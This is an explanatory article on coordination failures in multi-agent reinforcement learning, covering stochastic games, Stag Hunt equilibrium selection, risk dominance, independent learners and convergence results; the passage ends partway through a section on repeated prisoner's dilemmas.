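# Coordination failures and shared reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning, with and without human players

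## What is a stochastic game, and what counts as a coordination failure?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number as its reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents can settle into a stable pattern of behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than another stable pattern would. Economists and behavioural scientists study the same failure among people, often with games in which two players each choose between two actions.

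The stochastic game is the usual mathematical model for agents that interact over many steps. Computer scientists often call it a Markov game. Shapley (1953) defined it in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

### From one decision-maker to several

A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the player's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The player's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

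*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells. The player tries to step left or right, succeeds with probability 0.8, and stays in place otherwise. The only reward is a single 1 on entering the rightmost cell. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy is to always step right. Its expected return is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left cell, which is further from the reward.

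A second learner has no place in this model. As Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out, other agents can enter it only as part of the environment, with behaviour that never changes. A stochastic game makes room for them with two substitutions. The single action becomes a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, with one component for each of $n$ players, who all choose at the same moment. The single reward function becomes a list $R_1, \dots, R_n$, one per player. The transition rule now takes the joint action, so the players together decide both what each of them earns and which state they all face next. The expected return of player $i$ from state $s$ is

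$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

Here $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is the joint policy. Each player's return depends on every player's policy, and the group has no single number to maximise.

*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* gives a small example with two players and two states, rich and poor. In each round, each player either cooperates, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's, or defects, which leaves their own payoff unchanged. Cooperating raises the other player's payoff by more in the rich state than in the poor one. In one version of the game, the next round takes place in the rich state only if both players have just cooperated. A player who defects in the rich state avoids the immediate loss of 1 but sends both players to the poor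 state.

The discount factor keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite. If a game has a fixed number of steps, the sum is finite without discounting, so MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) allows $\gamma = 1$ in that case.

### Independent learning, equilibrium and Pareto comparison

The simplest way to train agents in a stochastic game is to ignore that it is a game. An independent learner improves its own reward and treats the other players as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán sets out when this is sound. If the others keep to fixed policies, player $i$ can average over their actions and faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the transition rule

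$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big)\, T(s' \mid s, (a_i, a_{-i})),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except $i$. The best policy in that process is exactly $i$'s best response to the others. But when the others are learning too, their policies $\pi_j$ change during training, $T_i$ changes with them, and the usual convergence guarantees for a single learner no longer apply.

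A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every alternative policy $\pi_i$ and every starting state $s$,

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi^*_{-i})}(s).$$

Shapley proved that such an equilibrium exists in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1964, Fink extended the result to many players with arbitrary rewards. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts this history. It is enough that there are finitely many players, states and actions, and that the discount factor is below 1 (*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, 2021). The equilibrium policies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state, and they may have to randomise.

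Fink's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, and many games have several. Convergence results for learning agents do not determine which one the agents will reach. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* about policy-gradient methods, which make small changes to a policy's parameters to raise its expected return. The known guarantees cover agents that start close enough to a suitably stable equilibrium, but they do not establish which equilibrium agents will reach from an arbitrary starting point.

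Pareto dominance gives a way to rank equilibria. One joint policy Pareto-dominates another if it gives every player at least as high a return and at least one player a higher one: $V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'}$ for all $i$, with strict inequality for some $i$. An equilibrium is Pareto-inferior if another equilibrium dominates it. Because the dominating policy must itself be an equilibrium, a joint policy that would be better for everyone, but that some player would deviate from, does not make an equilibrium Pareto-inferior in this sense.

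### What is repeated in a repeated stochastic game

A stochastic game already runs over many steps, so a "repeated stochastic game" has steps within each round as well as repeated rounds. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) defines every round as starting from the same fixed initial state. After each step, the round continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends, and a new round begins. The discount factor $\gamma$ therefore serves as the probability of continuing. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in the paper's experiments, a round would last 20 steps on average if nothing else ended it. A player's payoff for a round is the undiscounted sum of its rewards, and each player maximises its average payoff over infinitely many rounds.

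Players in this setting can remember earlier rounds and act on them, which makes threats possible. One player can cooperate for as long as the other does and punish afterwards. Munoz de Cote and Littman build on a version of the folk theorem, which shows that threats can support a wide range of outcomes. If the players can jointly achieve some set of average payoffs, and each player gets more than a hostile opponent could hold them to, then some equilibrium yields those payoffs.

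Much research on learning agents repeats a game in a weaker sense. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) have agents play the same game repeatedly, but the agents' policies cannot respond to earlier rounds, which affect behaviour only through the learning rule. Following the economics literature, they describe these as "games that are played repeatedly without being repeated games". The difference matters little in some games but decides the outcome in others, as the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma will show.

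### The Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt, joint risky action pays most, but acting alone pays less than the safe option. Two players each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or to forage for mushrooms, which either can do alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer write $h$ for the payoff when both hunt, $g$ for hunting alone, $c$ for foraging while the other hunts and $m$ for foraging when both forage, and they require $h > c \ge m > g$. In their simplest experiment they fix $h = 2$ and $c = m = 1$ and vary $g$. With $g = -2$ the game looks like this, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

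| | Hunt | Forage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt, since a player who switched to foraging would drop from 2 to 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to forage, since a player who hunted alone would drop from 1 to −2. In a third equilibrium, each player hunts with probability 3/4, but Peysakhovich and Lerer leave such mixed equilibria aside because learning moves away from them after the slightest disturbance. Mutual hunting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does.

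Risk dominance instead ranks equilibria by how well their actions do when a player is unsure what the partner will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, hunting gives an average payoff of $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-2) = 0$, while foraging gives 1. Mutual foraging is therefore risk-dominant here, although it gives each player half the payoff of mutual hunting.

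The same comparison gives a threshold. Suppose a player believes that the partner will hunt with probability $p$. Hunting is worthwhile if $ph + (1-p)g \ge pc + (1-p)m$, which holds when $p$ is at least

$$p^* = \frac{m - g}{(h - c) + (m - g)}.$$

With the payoffs in the table, $p^* = 3/4$, so a player should hunt only if at least 75 per cent sure that the partner will hunt too. Hunting is risk-dominant only if $p^*$ is below one half. Peysakhovich and Lerer reverse this test in a footnote, calling hunting risk-dominant when $p^*$ is above one half. The rest of the footnote supports the correct version, because it links risk dominance to the larger basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium. Learning leads to hunting when both players' beliefs start above $p^*$, so a high threshold gives hunting the smaller basin. Garrido-Merchán makes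 the comparison correctly for a Stag Hunt with other payoffs, by squaring what a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger square is risk-dominant. For the table above, the squares are $(2-1)^2 = 1$ for hunting and $(1+2)^2 = 9$ for foraging, so foraging is risk-dominant.

With the other payoffs fixed, the penalty $g$ determines which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Raising $g$ from −2 to 0.5 leaves both equilibria and their payoffs unchanged, but it lowers the threshold to 1/3 and makes mutual hunting risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The safe equilibrium is therefore not risk-dominant in every Stag Hunt, though authors often describe the game that way, including Peysakhovich and Lerer in their introduction.

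In a game with many states, hunting and foraging stand for whole policies, and each entry in the table gives the players' expected returns from one pair of policies.

### Three failures that look alike

When agents do worse together than they could have, they may have settled on a Pareto-inferior equilibrium, they may be following mismatched conventions, or they may be defecting in a social dilemma. We can tell these cases apart by checking whether the outcome they reached is an equilibrium and whether the better outcome they missed is one.

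In the Stag Hunt, two agents that both forage have reached an equilibrium but missed a better one, in which both hunt. Their interests do not conflict, since both rank mutual hunting first, and the problem would disappear if either could be sure that the other would hunt. Memory of earlier rounds would not add a better equilibrium because, as Peysakhovich and Lerer observe, the best outcome is already an equilibrium of a single round.

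Mismatched conventions are another matter. A convention is one of several equally good ways of coordinating, which works only if all players use the same one. Two people who walk towards each other in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two matching outcomes are equilibria, but a mismatch is not, because either player could earn 1 instead of 0 by switching while the other stayed put. If both switch, they mismatch again. The two conventions tie on both payoff dominance and risk dominance, so neither criterion helps players choose, and players who pick at random mismatch half the time. Garrido-Merchán notes that a central planner who issues both actions never has this problem. Separate agents can avoid it if they share a tie-breaking rule or a source of randomness.

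In a closely related game, the players prefer different outcomes. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the battle of the sexes, two players earn 2 and 1 if they meet at the opera, 1 and 2 if they meet at the football, and nothing if they go to different places. Neither meeting place Pareto-dominates the other. There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise, miss each other with probability 5/9 and expect only 2/3 each, less than either would get by meeting at their less preferred venue. This mixed equilibrium is Pareto-inferior, so a single game can contain more than one kind of failure.

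In a social dilemma each player gains by defecting, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is worse for both players than mutual cooperation, but it is not a Pareto-inferior equilibrium as defined above, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round. Knowing that the other player will cooperate would solve the Stag Hunt, but it doesn't help here because a player with that knowledge still earns 2 more by defecting.

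Some authors use "social dilemma" more widely. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) requires mutual cooperation to give a higher payoff than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. It also requires at least one of two motives for defecting. Greed is present when defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating, and fear is present when defecting against a defector does. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, while the Stag Hunt has only fear but still qualifies. This wider definition is reasonable, but the narrower one separates the Stag Hunt, where reassurance that the other player will cooperate is enough, from the prisoner's dilemma, where it is useless.

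Memory can move a game from one class to the other. Suppose two players repeat this prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this strategy sustains cooperation once the discount factor $\gamma$ reaches 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.4$, a player earns 5.0 by always cooperating and 5.67 by defecting. At $\gamma = 0.6$, cooperating earns 7.5 and defecting earns 6.5. He argues that an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured this threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

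The state of a game can serve as a memory of past play. In the game with a rich and a poor state, suppose the benefit in the rich state is 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and each agent either always defects or cooperates only in the rich state. A single round in the rich state is a prisoner's dilemma, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 3 for a lone defector. Over the whole game, starting from the rich state, two conditional cooperators earn 20 each. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, while the cooperator loses 1. Two defectors earn nothing. These returns satisfy $20 > 3 \ge 0 > -1$, which is Peysakhovich and Lerer's condition for a Stag Hunt. Agents that end up defecting in this game have therefore missed a better equilibrium, even though each round, taken alone, is a social dilemma.

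Many attempts to prevent these failures change the agents' training rewards. A shared reward is any training reward that counts other players' payoffs as well as the agent's own. In the extreme case, called common reward, every agent receives the same reward, such as the sum of all players' payoffs.

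## Why do independent learners settle on the worse equilibrium?

In a Stag Hunt, hunting gives a higher expected reward than the safe alternative only if the partner is likely enough to hunt too, and early in training the partner often isn't. The required probability depends on all four payoffs, including the two for mismatched choices, which neither player receives once play has settled.

### From beliefs to basins

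Peysakhovich and Lerer explain the process with a very simple learner. Each player holds a belief $p$, the probability that the partner will hunt, and moves it toward what the partner does after each play. The player hunts if $p$ is above the threshold $p^* = (m-g)/\big((h-c)+(m-g)\big)$, where $h-c$ is the gain from joining a partner who hunts and $m-g$ is the loss from hunting alone. With $g = -2$, the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, so the threshold is 3/4.

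If both players start above the threshold of 0.75, both hunt. Seeing the other hunt raises each player's belief, so they keep hunting. If both start below the threshold, they forage and their beliefs fall. Suppose the two starting beliefs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both then exceed 0.75 in $0.25^2$, or 6.25 per cent, of cases, and both fall short of it in $0.75^2$, or 56.25 per cent. In the remaining 37.5 per cent, one player hunts while the other forages. The hunter's belief falls, the forager's rises, and the outcome depends on whose belief crosses the threshold first.

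With $g = 0.5$ and a threshold of 1/3, both players start above the threshold in 44 per cent of cases and both start below it in 11 per cent.

### The same threshold in a policy gradient

Most reinforcement learners hold no explicit beliefs, but the threshold governs them too. A softmax policy converts adjustable numbers into action probabilities. With two actions one number per player is enough: player 1 hunts with probability $x_1 = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_1})$, and training adjusts $\theta_1$. If player 2 hunts with probability $x_2$, player 1 expects

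$$J_1 = x_1\big[x_2 h + (1-x_2)g\big] + (1-x_1)\big[x_2 c + (1-x_2)m\big].$$

Because $dx_1/d\theta_1 = x_1(1-x_1)$, the gradient that player 1 follows is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \theta_1} = x_1(1-x_1)\,\big[(h-c)+(m-g)\big]\,(x_2 - p^*).$$

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so player 1 learns to hunt more if $x_2$ is above $p^*$ and less if it is below. The threshold now applies to the partner's actual behaviour instead of player 1's belief about it. The payoffs $c$ and $g$ occur only when the two actions differ, which never happens at either equilibrium, but they help set the threshold that determines which equilibrium the players reach.

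An untrained softmax policy usually gives each action about the same probability. Two such agents start near $x_1 = x_2 = 1/2$, where the gradient points towards foraging whenever $p^*$ exceeds one half. Agents that start this way therefore converge to the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other equilibrium has a higher payoff.

The outcome is harder to predict when the agents start on opposite sides of the threshold. The factor $x_1(1-x_1)$ shrinks as a policy approaches certainty, so an agent that nearly always chooses the same action changes slowly. In the game with threshold 3/4, equal learning rates and exact gradients, suppose one agent starts by hunting 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The second rises above the threshold before the first falls below it, and both end up hunting. If the second starts at 40 per cent instead, the first falls below the threshold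 before the second rises above it, and both end up foraging. About a fifth of all pairs of starting probabilities lead to hunting.

Shcherbinin and colleagues ran ordinary policy gradient on their own Stag Hunt from each point of a 21-by-21 grid of hunting probabilities, and 27.0 per cent of the points led to mutual hunting. Raising the learning rate to match the update size of a rival method did not help; the share was 27.2 per cent. The results of Peysakhovich and Lerer's softmax agents also depended on $g$, and their selfish agents did poorly in grid-world versions of the game too.

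### Rare mistakes in the long run

The learners described so far stay at the first equilibrium they reach, but agents that explore or make mistakes can leave it. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied where a finite population of such agents spends its time in the long run. In their model, the currently more successful action spreads, but in every period each player has a small chance of departing from that rule, called a "mutation". As the mutation rate goes to zero, the population spends almost all its time at a small set of outcomes, which later authors call stochastically stable. In a symmetric two-action game with two strict equilibria, where any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff, the stable outcome is the risk-dominant equilibrium.

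*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) gives an example that shows why independent learners settle on the worse equilibrium. Two players who both choose action 1 earn 8 each, and two who both choose action 2 earn 6 each. If they differ, the player of action 1 gets 0 and the player of action 2 gets 4. Action 1 is the better reply only when more than 60% of the others play it, so action 2 is risk-dominant. Suppose 100 players each play all the others, and everyone chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous period. When all play action 1, it takes 40 simultaneous mistakes to move the population to action 2. Moving it back takes 61. If each mistake has probability $\varepsilon$, the probabilities of these two shifts shrink roughly as $\varepsilon^{40}$ and $\varepsilon^{61}$, so for small $\varepsilon$ the population spends nearly all its time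 playing action 2 and earning 6.

This ranking does not predict the outcome of a training run. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance of 40 or more mistakes in one period is about one in $10^{52}$, so a population of that size would in practice stay at whichever equilibrium it reached first. Switches between equilibria happen sooner in small groups and at higher mistake rates. Otherwise, the starting point matters more than the long-run limit.

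Bergin and Lipman question a different assumption, that mistakes are equally likely everywhere. If mutations stand for experiments, they argue, players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment. In their example, let the mutation rate be $\varepsilon$ in states that lead to action 2 and $\varepsilon^a$ in states that lead to action 1. In a large population, any $a$ above 3/2 reverses the prediction and keeps the players at 8 each. The mutation rate has to vanish faster at the better equilibrium; making mistakes there a fixed number of times rarer is not enough. They also prove more generally that, for any long-run outcome that is possible without mutations, some choice of small mutation rates brings the process arbitrarily close to it. The model therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium because of how exploration works in it, and a designer of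 learning agents can choose how they explore.

Thirty years later Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, turned this objection into a learning rule for discounted stochastic games. Each player forms a belief about the others' policies, plays a slightly randomised best response for a long stretch, and then tests the belief against what it observed. The player replaces a belief that fails the test, and may also replace one that passes, with a probability that falls as the player's expected return rises. In the limit of rare exploration and rare test errors, play stays close to equilibria that maximise the return of the worst-off player, provided that exploration depends on return in the same way for all players. This is because the player with the lowest return is the most likely to disrupt an equilibrium, so equilibria that give that player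 a higher return last longer. In a Stag Hunt, the rule favours mutual hunting even where foraging is risk-dominant.

Wang and Wu apply their result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient enough and can remember and monitor enough, every stable outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than it would earn in the one-round competitive equilibrium. The equilibrium that is better for the learners is therefore collusion, which harms their customers.

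Other learning rules also differ in which equilibrium they select. Under log-linear learning, players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more reward. In the Stag Hunt with $g = -2$, a player loses 1 by leaving mutual hunting and 3 by leaving mutual foraging, so hunting breaks down more often. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends such rules to stochastic games and tests them in a two-stage Stag Hunt. Log-linear learning settled on the safe action in both stages, as the theory predicts. In theory, a rule that Marden and colleagues designed to find Pareto-dominant outcomes leads to the risky action in both stages. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) studies perturbed learning automata, which reinforce actions that earned high rewards and occasionally choose at random.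 It reports that play can settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, and traces this to what a player loses when the other deviates.

An agent's attitude to risk matters as well. One standard way to model it replaces the average payoff with $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$, where a positive $\beta$ gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative $\beta$ to bad ones. The hunting threshold becomes

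$$p^*_\beta = \frac{e^{\beta m} - e^{\beta g}}{(e^{\beta h} - e^{\beta c}) + (e^{\beta m} - e^{\beta g})}.$$

With $g = -2$, a risk-seeking player with $\beta = 1$ will hunt if it believes the probability that its partner hunts is at least 0.36, while a risk-averse player with $\beta = -1$ needs a probability of 0.97. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) applies the entropic risk measure to the long-run model. Sufficiently risk-seeking populations settle on a strongly payoff-dominant equilibrium, while sufficiently risk-averse populations settle on the equilibrium whose worst possible payoff is highest.

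*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows a similar switch in a Stag Hunt played over many steps. Mutual hunting gave each player 4, foraging gave 2 and hunting alone gave 0, so in a single round hunting has the higher expected reward only if the partner is more than 50% likely to hunt. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant in one round, although the paper describes the safe one that way. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt, with team returns near 60, and the most risk-averse learned to forage, with returns near 20. When the experimenters disturbed the partner's behaviour, the foragers kept most of their return and the hunters' fell sharply.

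### What time and space add

In a two-by-two stag hunt, agents that choose at random hunt together a quarter of the time, so both soon learn the reward for doing so. If hunting together takes a series of coordinated moves, agents that explore at random may never complete the series and learn its reward.

The odds that two independent learners complete a joint manoeuvre by chance fall quickly as it gets longer. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes independent learners that each had their own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. They had eight actions and still chose at random 10 per cent of the time by the end of training, so an agent with a settled habit would take any particular other action on 1.25 per cent of steps. Two agents would make a particular pair of unusual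 moves together about once in 6,400 steps. They would complete a joint manoeuvre that needed three such pairs in a row about once in 260 billion attempts, whereas one agent would complete its half about once in 512,000. Each time an agent tries its half without the partner, it gets the poor payoff for hunting alone and learns to avoid the attempt.

In Leibo and colleagues' game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey through a grid. When one touches it, both receive a team reward if the other is close enough. A lone wolf only has to chase, but a pair must also stay together or wait for each other. The wolves learned to capture the prey together more often when the team reward was larger or when the other wolf could be farther away and still count as close enough. Allowing a larger distance also makes accidental joint captures more likely, which gives the wolves more chances to discover the value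 of capturing together.

An agent's capacity to learn complicated policies affects cooperation separately from the payoffs. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary of the same work, reports that agents with more of this capacity cooperated more in Wolfpack but less in Gathering, a game where two agents compete for apples and can temporarily remove each other. The harder skill is hunting together in Wolfpack and attacking effectively in Gathering. Yet when Leibo and colleagues let cooperative and uncooperative policies play each other and tabulated the returns, the returns in both games formed a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. The result also means that the lone wolves were not necessarily at a Pareto-inferior equilibrium, and that Wolfpack is better evidence about learning difficulty than about equilibrium selection.

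Newer algorithms have not removed the difficulty. In 2026 Shcherbinin and colleagues trained independent agents with a modern policy-gradient method on Overcooked, a cooking game, in a layout where neither cook can make a dish alone. The median final return over 25 runs was zero.

### What convergence theory guarantees

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, proved the main positive result for general stochastic games. They call an equilibrium $\pi^*$ stable if, for every nearby joint policy $\pi$, the players' combined gradients $v(\pi)$ point back towards it:

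$$\langle v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0.$$

Policy gradient that starts close enough to such an equilibrium converges to it with high probability, even when the agents estimate their gradients from sampled episodes. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ episodes. If the equilibrium policies are deterministic, a slightly modified algorithm reaches the equilibrium in a finite number of episodes.

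Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt pass this test. If both players hunt with the same probability $x$ and $g = -2$, the expression near mutual foraging equals $8x^2 - 6x$, which is negative for $0 < x < 3/4$. Near mutual hunting, with $y = 1 - x$, it equals $8y^2 - 2y$, which is negative for $3/4 < x < 1$. The theorem therefore gives the same guarantee for the bad equilibrium as for the good one, and over a wider range of $x$.

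In many stochastic games the policies of independent learners never converge, so theorists study the average of play over time. They usually measure regret, the gap between what a player earned and what the best fixed alternative would have earned in hindsight. In a game with a single state, efficient algorithms drive average regret to zero. If every player uses one, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

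Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, showed that this success does not extend to games with many states. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee every player vanishing regret when all of them run it. This result already holds with two players if policies may depend only on the current state, and with three if policies may use the whole history. It holds even when a central computer knows the rules of the game and controls every player. If the rules are unknown, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of players, regardless of computing power.

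Their proof turns any such algorithm into a method for finding approximate Nash equilibria of ordinary two-player matrix games. This is one of the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. The computational results depend on that belief, but the result about the number of episodes does not.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm for players that see only their own feedback and have no communication or shared randomness. Their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ episodes of $H$ steps. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes in a one-step game and about 1,300 times as many in a ten-step game. For discounted games, the algorithm takes more than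 polynomial time but less than exponential time.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach high accuracy. This argument assumes that the hardest PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than Foster and colleagues' results require.

D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the outcomes reached by two algorithms close to those in common use. One is a policy-gradient method, and the other is an actor-critic method, in which one component estimates the value of actions while another adjusts the policy. In the long run, both algorithms avoid regret over the choice of action at each state and accurately estimate the value of the current joint policy. D'Andrea and Light prove that these two properties lead average play to a set of outcomes they call Markov Bayes coarse correlated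 equilibria.

In such an equilibrium, a random draw picks a joint policy, and the players see the current state but not the draw. No player can gain by replacing its next action with a fixed one if everyone follows the drawn policy afterwards. This condition is weaker than the one behind the hardness results because it only rules out gains from changing one action at a time, not a whole policy, so the learners can meet it in reasonable time. For the policy-gradient method, the remaining gain from deviating falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so cutting it tenfold takes at most about a thousand times as many episodes.

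For a Stag Hunt with one state, the new concept reduces to an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. Hunting together forever, foraging together forever, and any mix of the two all qualify. With a payoff of 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, the guarantee is compatible with any average from 1 to 2. D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse, that for every equilibrium in their set, some algorithms with the two properties converge to it, so no analysis that assumes only those properties can rule out the worse equilibrium.

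Agents in a small Stag Hunt miss the better equilibrium and forage instead because of where they start and how they explore. Both equilibria are easy to find, so the hardness results do not explain this failure. Those results concern the worst cases among all stochastic games, in which even finding an equilibrium may be infeasible.

### Q-learners that usually hunted

Some independent learners do much better than this account might suggest. In *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, Kimbrough and Lu (2005) had pairs of Q-learners play a series of two-by-two games and concluded that Pareto-optimal outcomes usually prevail. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the long-term return from each action in each state. Here the state was the outcome of the previous round, and the discount factor was 0.95. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds, and Kimbrough and Lu counted outcomes over the last 100 rounds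 of each of 100 runs.

In their Stag Hunt, mutual hunting gives each agent a reward of 5, hunting alone gives 0, foraging beside a hunter gives 3, and mutual foraging gives $\delta$, which they varied up to 3. The threshold is therefore $p^* = \delta/(2+\delta)$. The agents explored in one of two ways. Under ε-greedy exploration, they took the action with the higher estimate 99 per cent of the time and the other action 1 per cent of the time. Under softmax exploration, they first chose more randomly, became steadily greedier over roughly the first 62,000 rounds, and then switched to the 1 per cent rule.

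| $\delta$ | Threshold $p^*$ | Mutual hunting, ε-greedy | Mutual hunting, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 95% | 97% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 89% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 78% | 95% |
| 2.5 | 0.56 | 59% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 53% | 35% |

Most of these results agree with the threshold account. For $\delta$ below 2, risk dominance and payoff dominance both predict mutual hunting. As $\delta$ rises, hunting becomes rarer under both exploration rules. The exceptions are the last two rows, where foraging is risk-dominant. At $\delta = 2.5$ both kinds of agent still mostly hunted, and at $\delta = 3$ the ε-greedy agents hunted slightly more often than not.

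The exploration method affects how often agents hunt, but the direction of the effect depends on $\delta$. Softmax agents hunted more than ε-greedy agents at $\delta = 2.5$ and less at $\delta = 3$, with a sudden drop between the two values. A likely reason is that a long period of free exploration gives both softmax agents a similar, well-sampled picture of a partner who mixes the two actions, so most pairs settle on the same equilibrium. The ε-greedy agents commit early, so luck in the first rounds splits the pairs more evenly between the two equilibria.

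Memory and patience may also have helped. An agent that remembers the last round can return to hunting after its partner briefly explores another action. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reward lost in a few rounds of hunting alone is small compared with a long future at 5 per round. Kimbrough and Lu found similar results with a memory of two rounds, but they report no results for agents without memory, so the size of memory's effect is unknown.

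The same two features complicate their claim that Pareto outcomes beat Nash equilibria. In some of their prisoner's dilemmas, the agents often cooperated. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round, but it can be one among patient players who remember the last round. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players cooperated in only 35 per cent of rounds under ε-greedy exploration and 8 per cent under softmax.

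Kimbrough and Lu's Stag Hunts were also mild. A lone hunter got 0 rather than a negative payoff, and the threshold never rose above 0.6. With $\delta = 3$ and a payoff of −3 for hunting alone, the threshold would have been 0.75, and two players with random starting beliefs would both have begun as foragers in more than half of cases.

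## Can agents reach the better equilibrium without a change in their rewards?

Repeating a game can make a good outcome an equilibrium without changing the payoffs of each round, because players who remember earlier rounds can punish a defector. By the folk theorem, the threat of punishment can support a wide range of outcomes if the players are patient enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure at least the mutual-defection payoff by defecting, so these outcomes include any feasible one that both players prefer to mutual defection.

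### How much patience cooperation takes

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector earns 50 and the exploited cooperator 12. Two defectors earn 25 each, and two cooperators earn $R$ each, where $R$ is 32, 40 or 48. Economists usually write the discount factor as $\delta$. Suppose both players follow grim trigger, which means that they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns $R$ in every round. A player who defects earns 50 once and 25 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

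$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge 50 + \frac{25\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{50-R}{25}.$$

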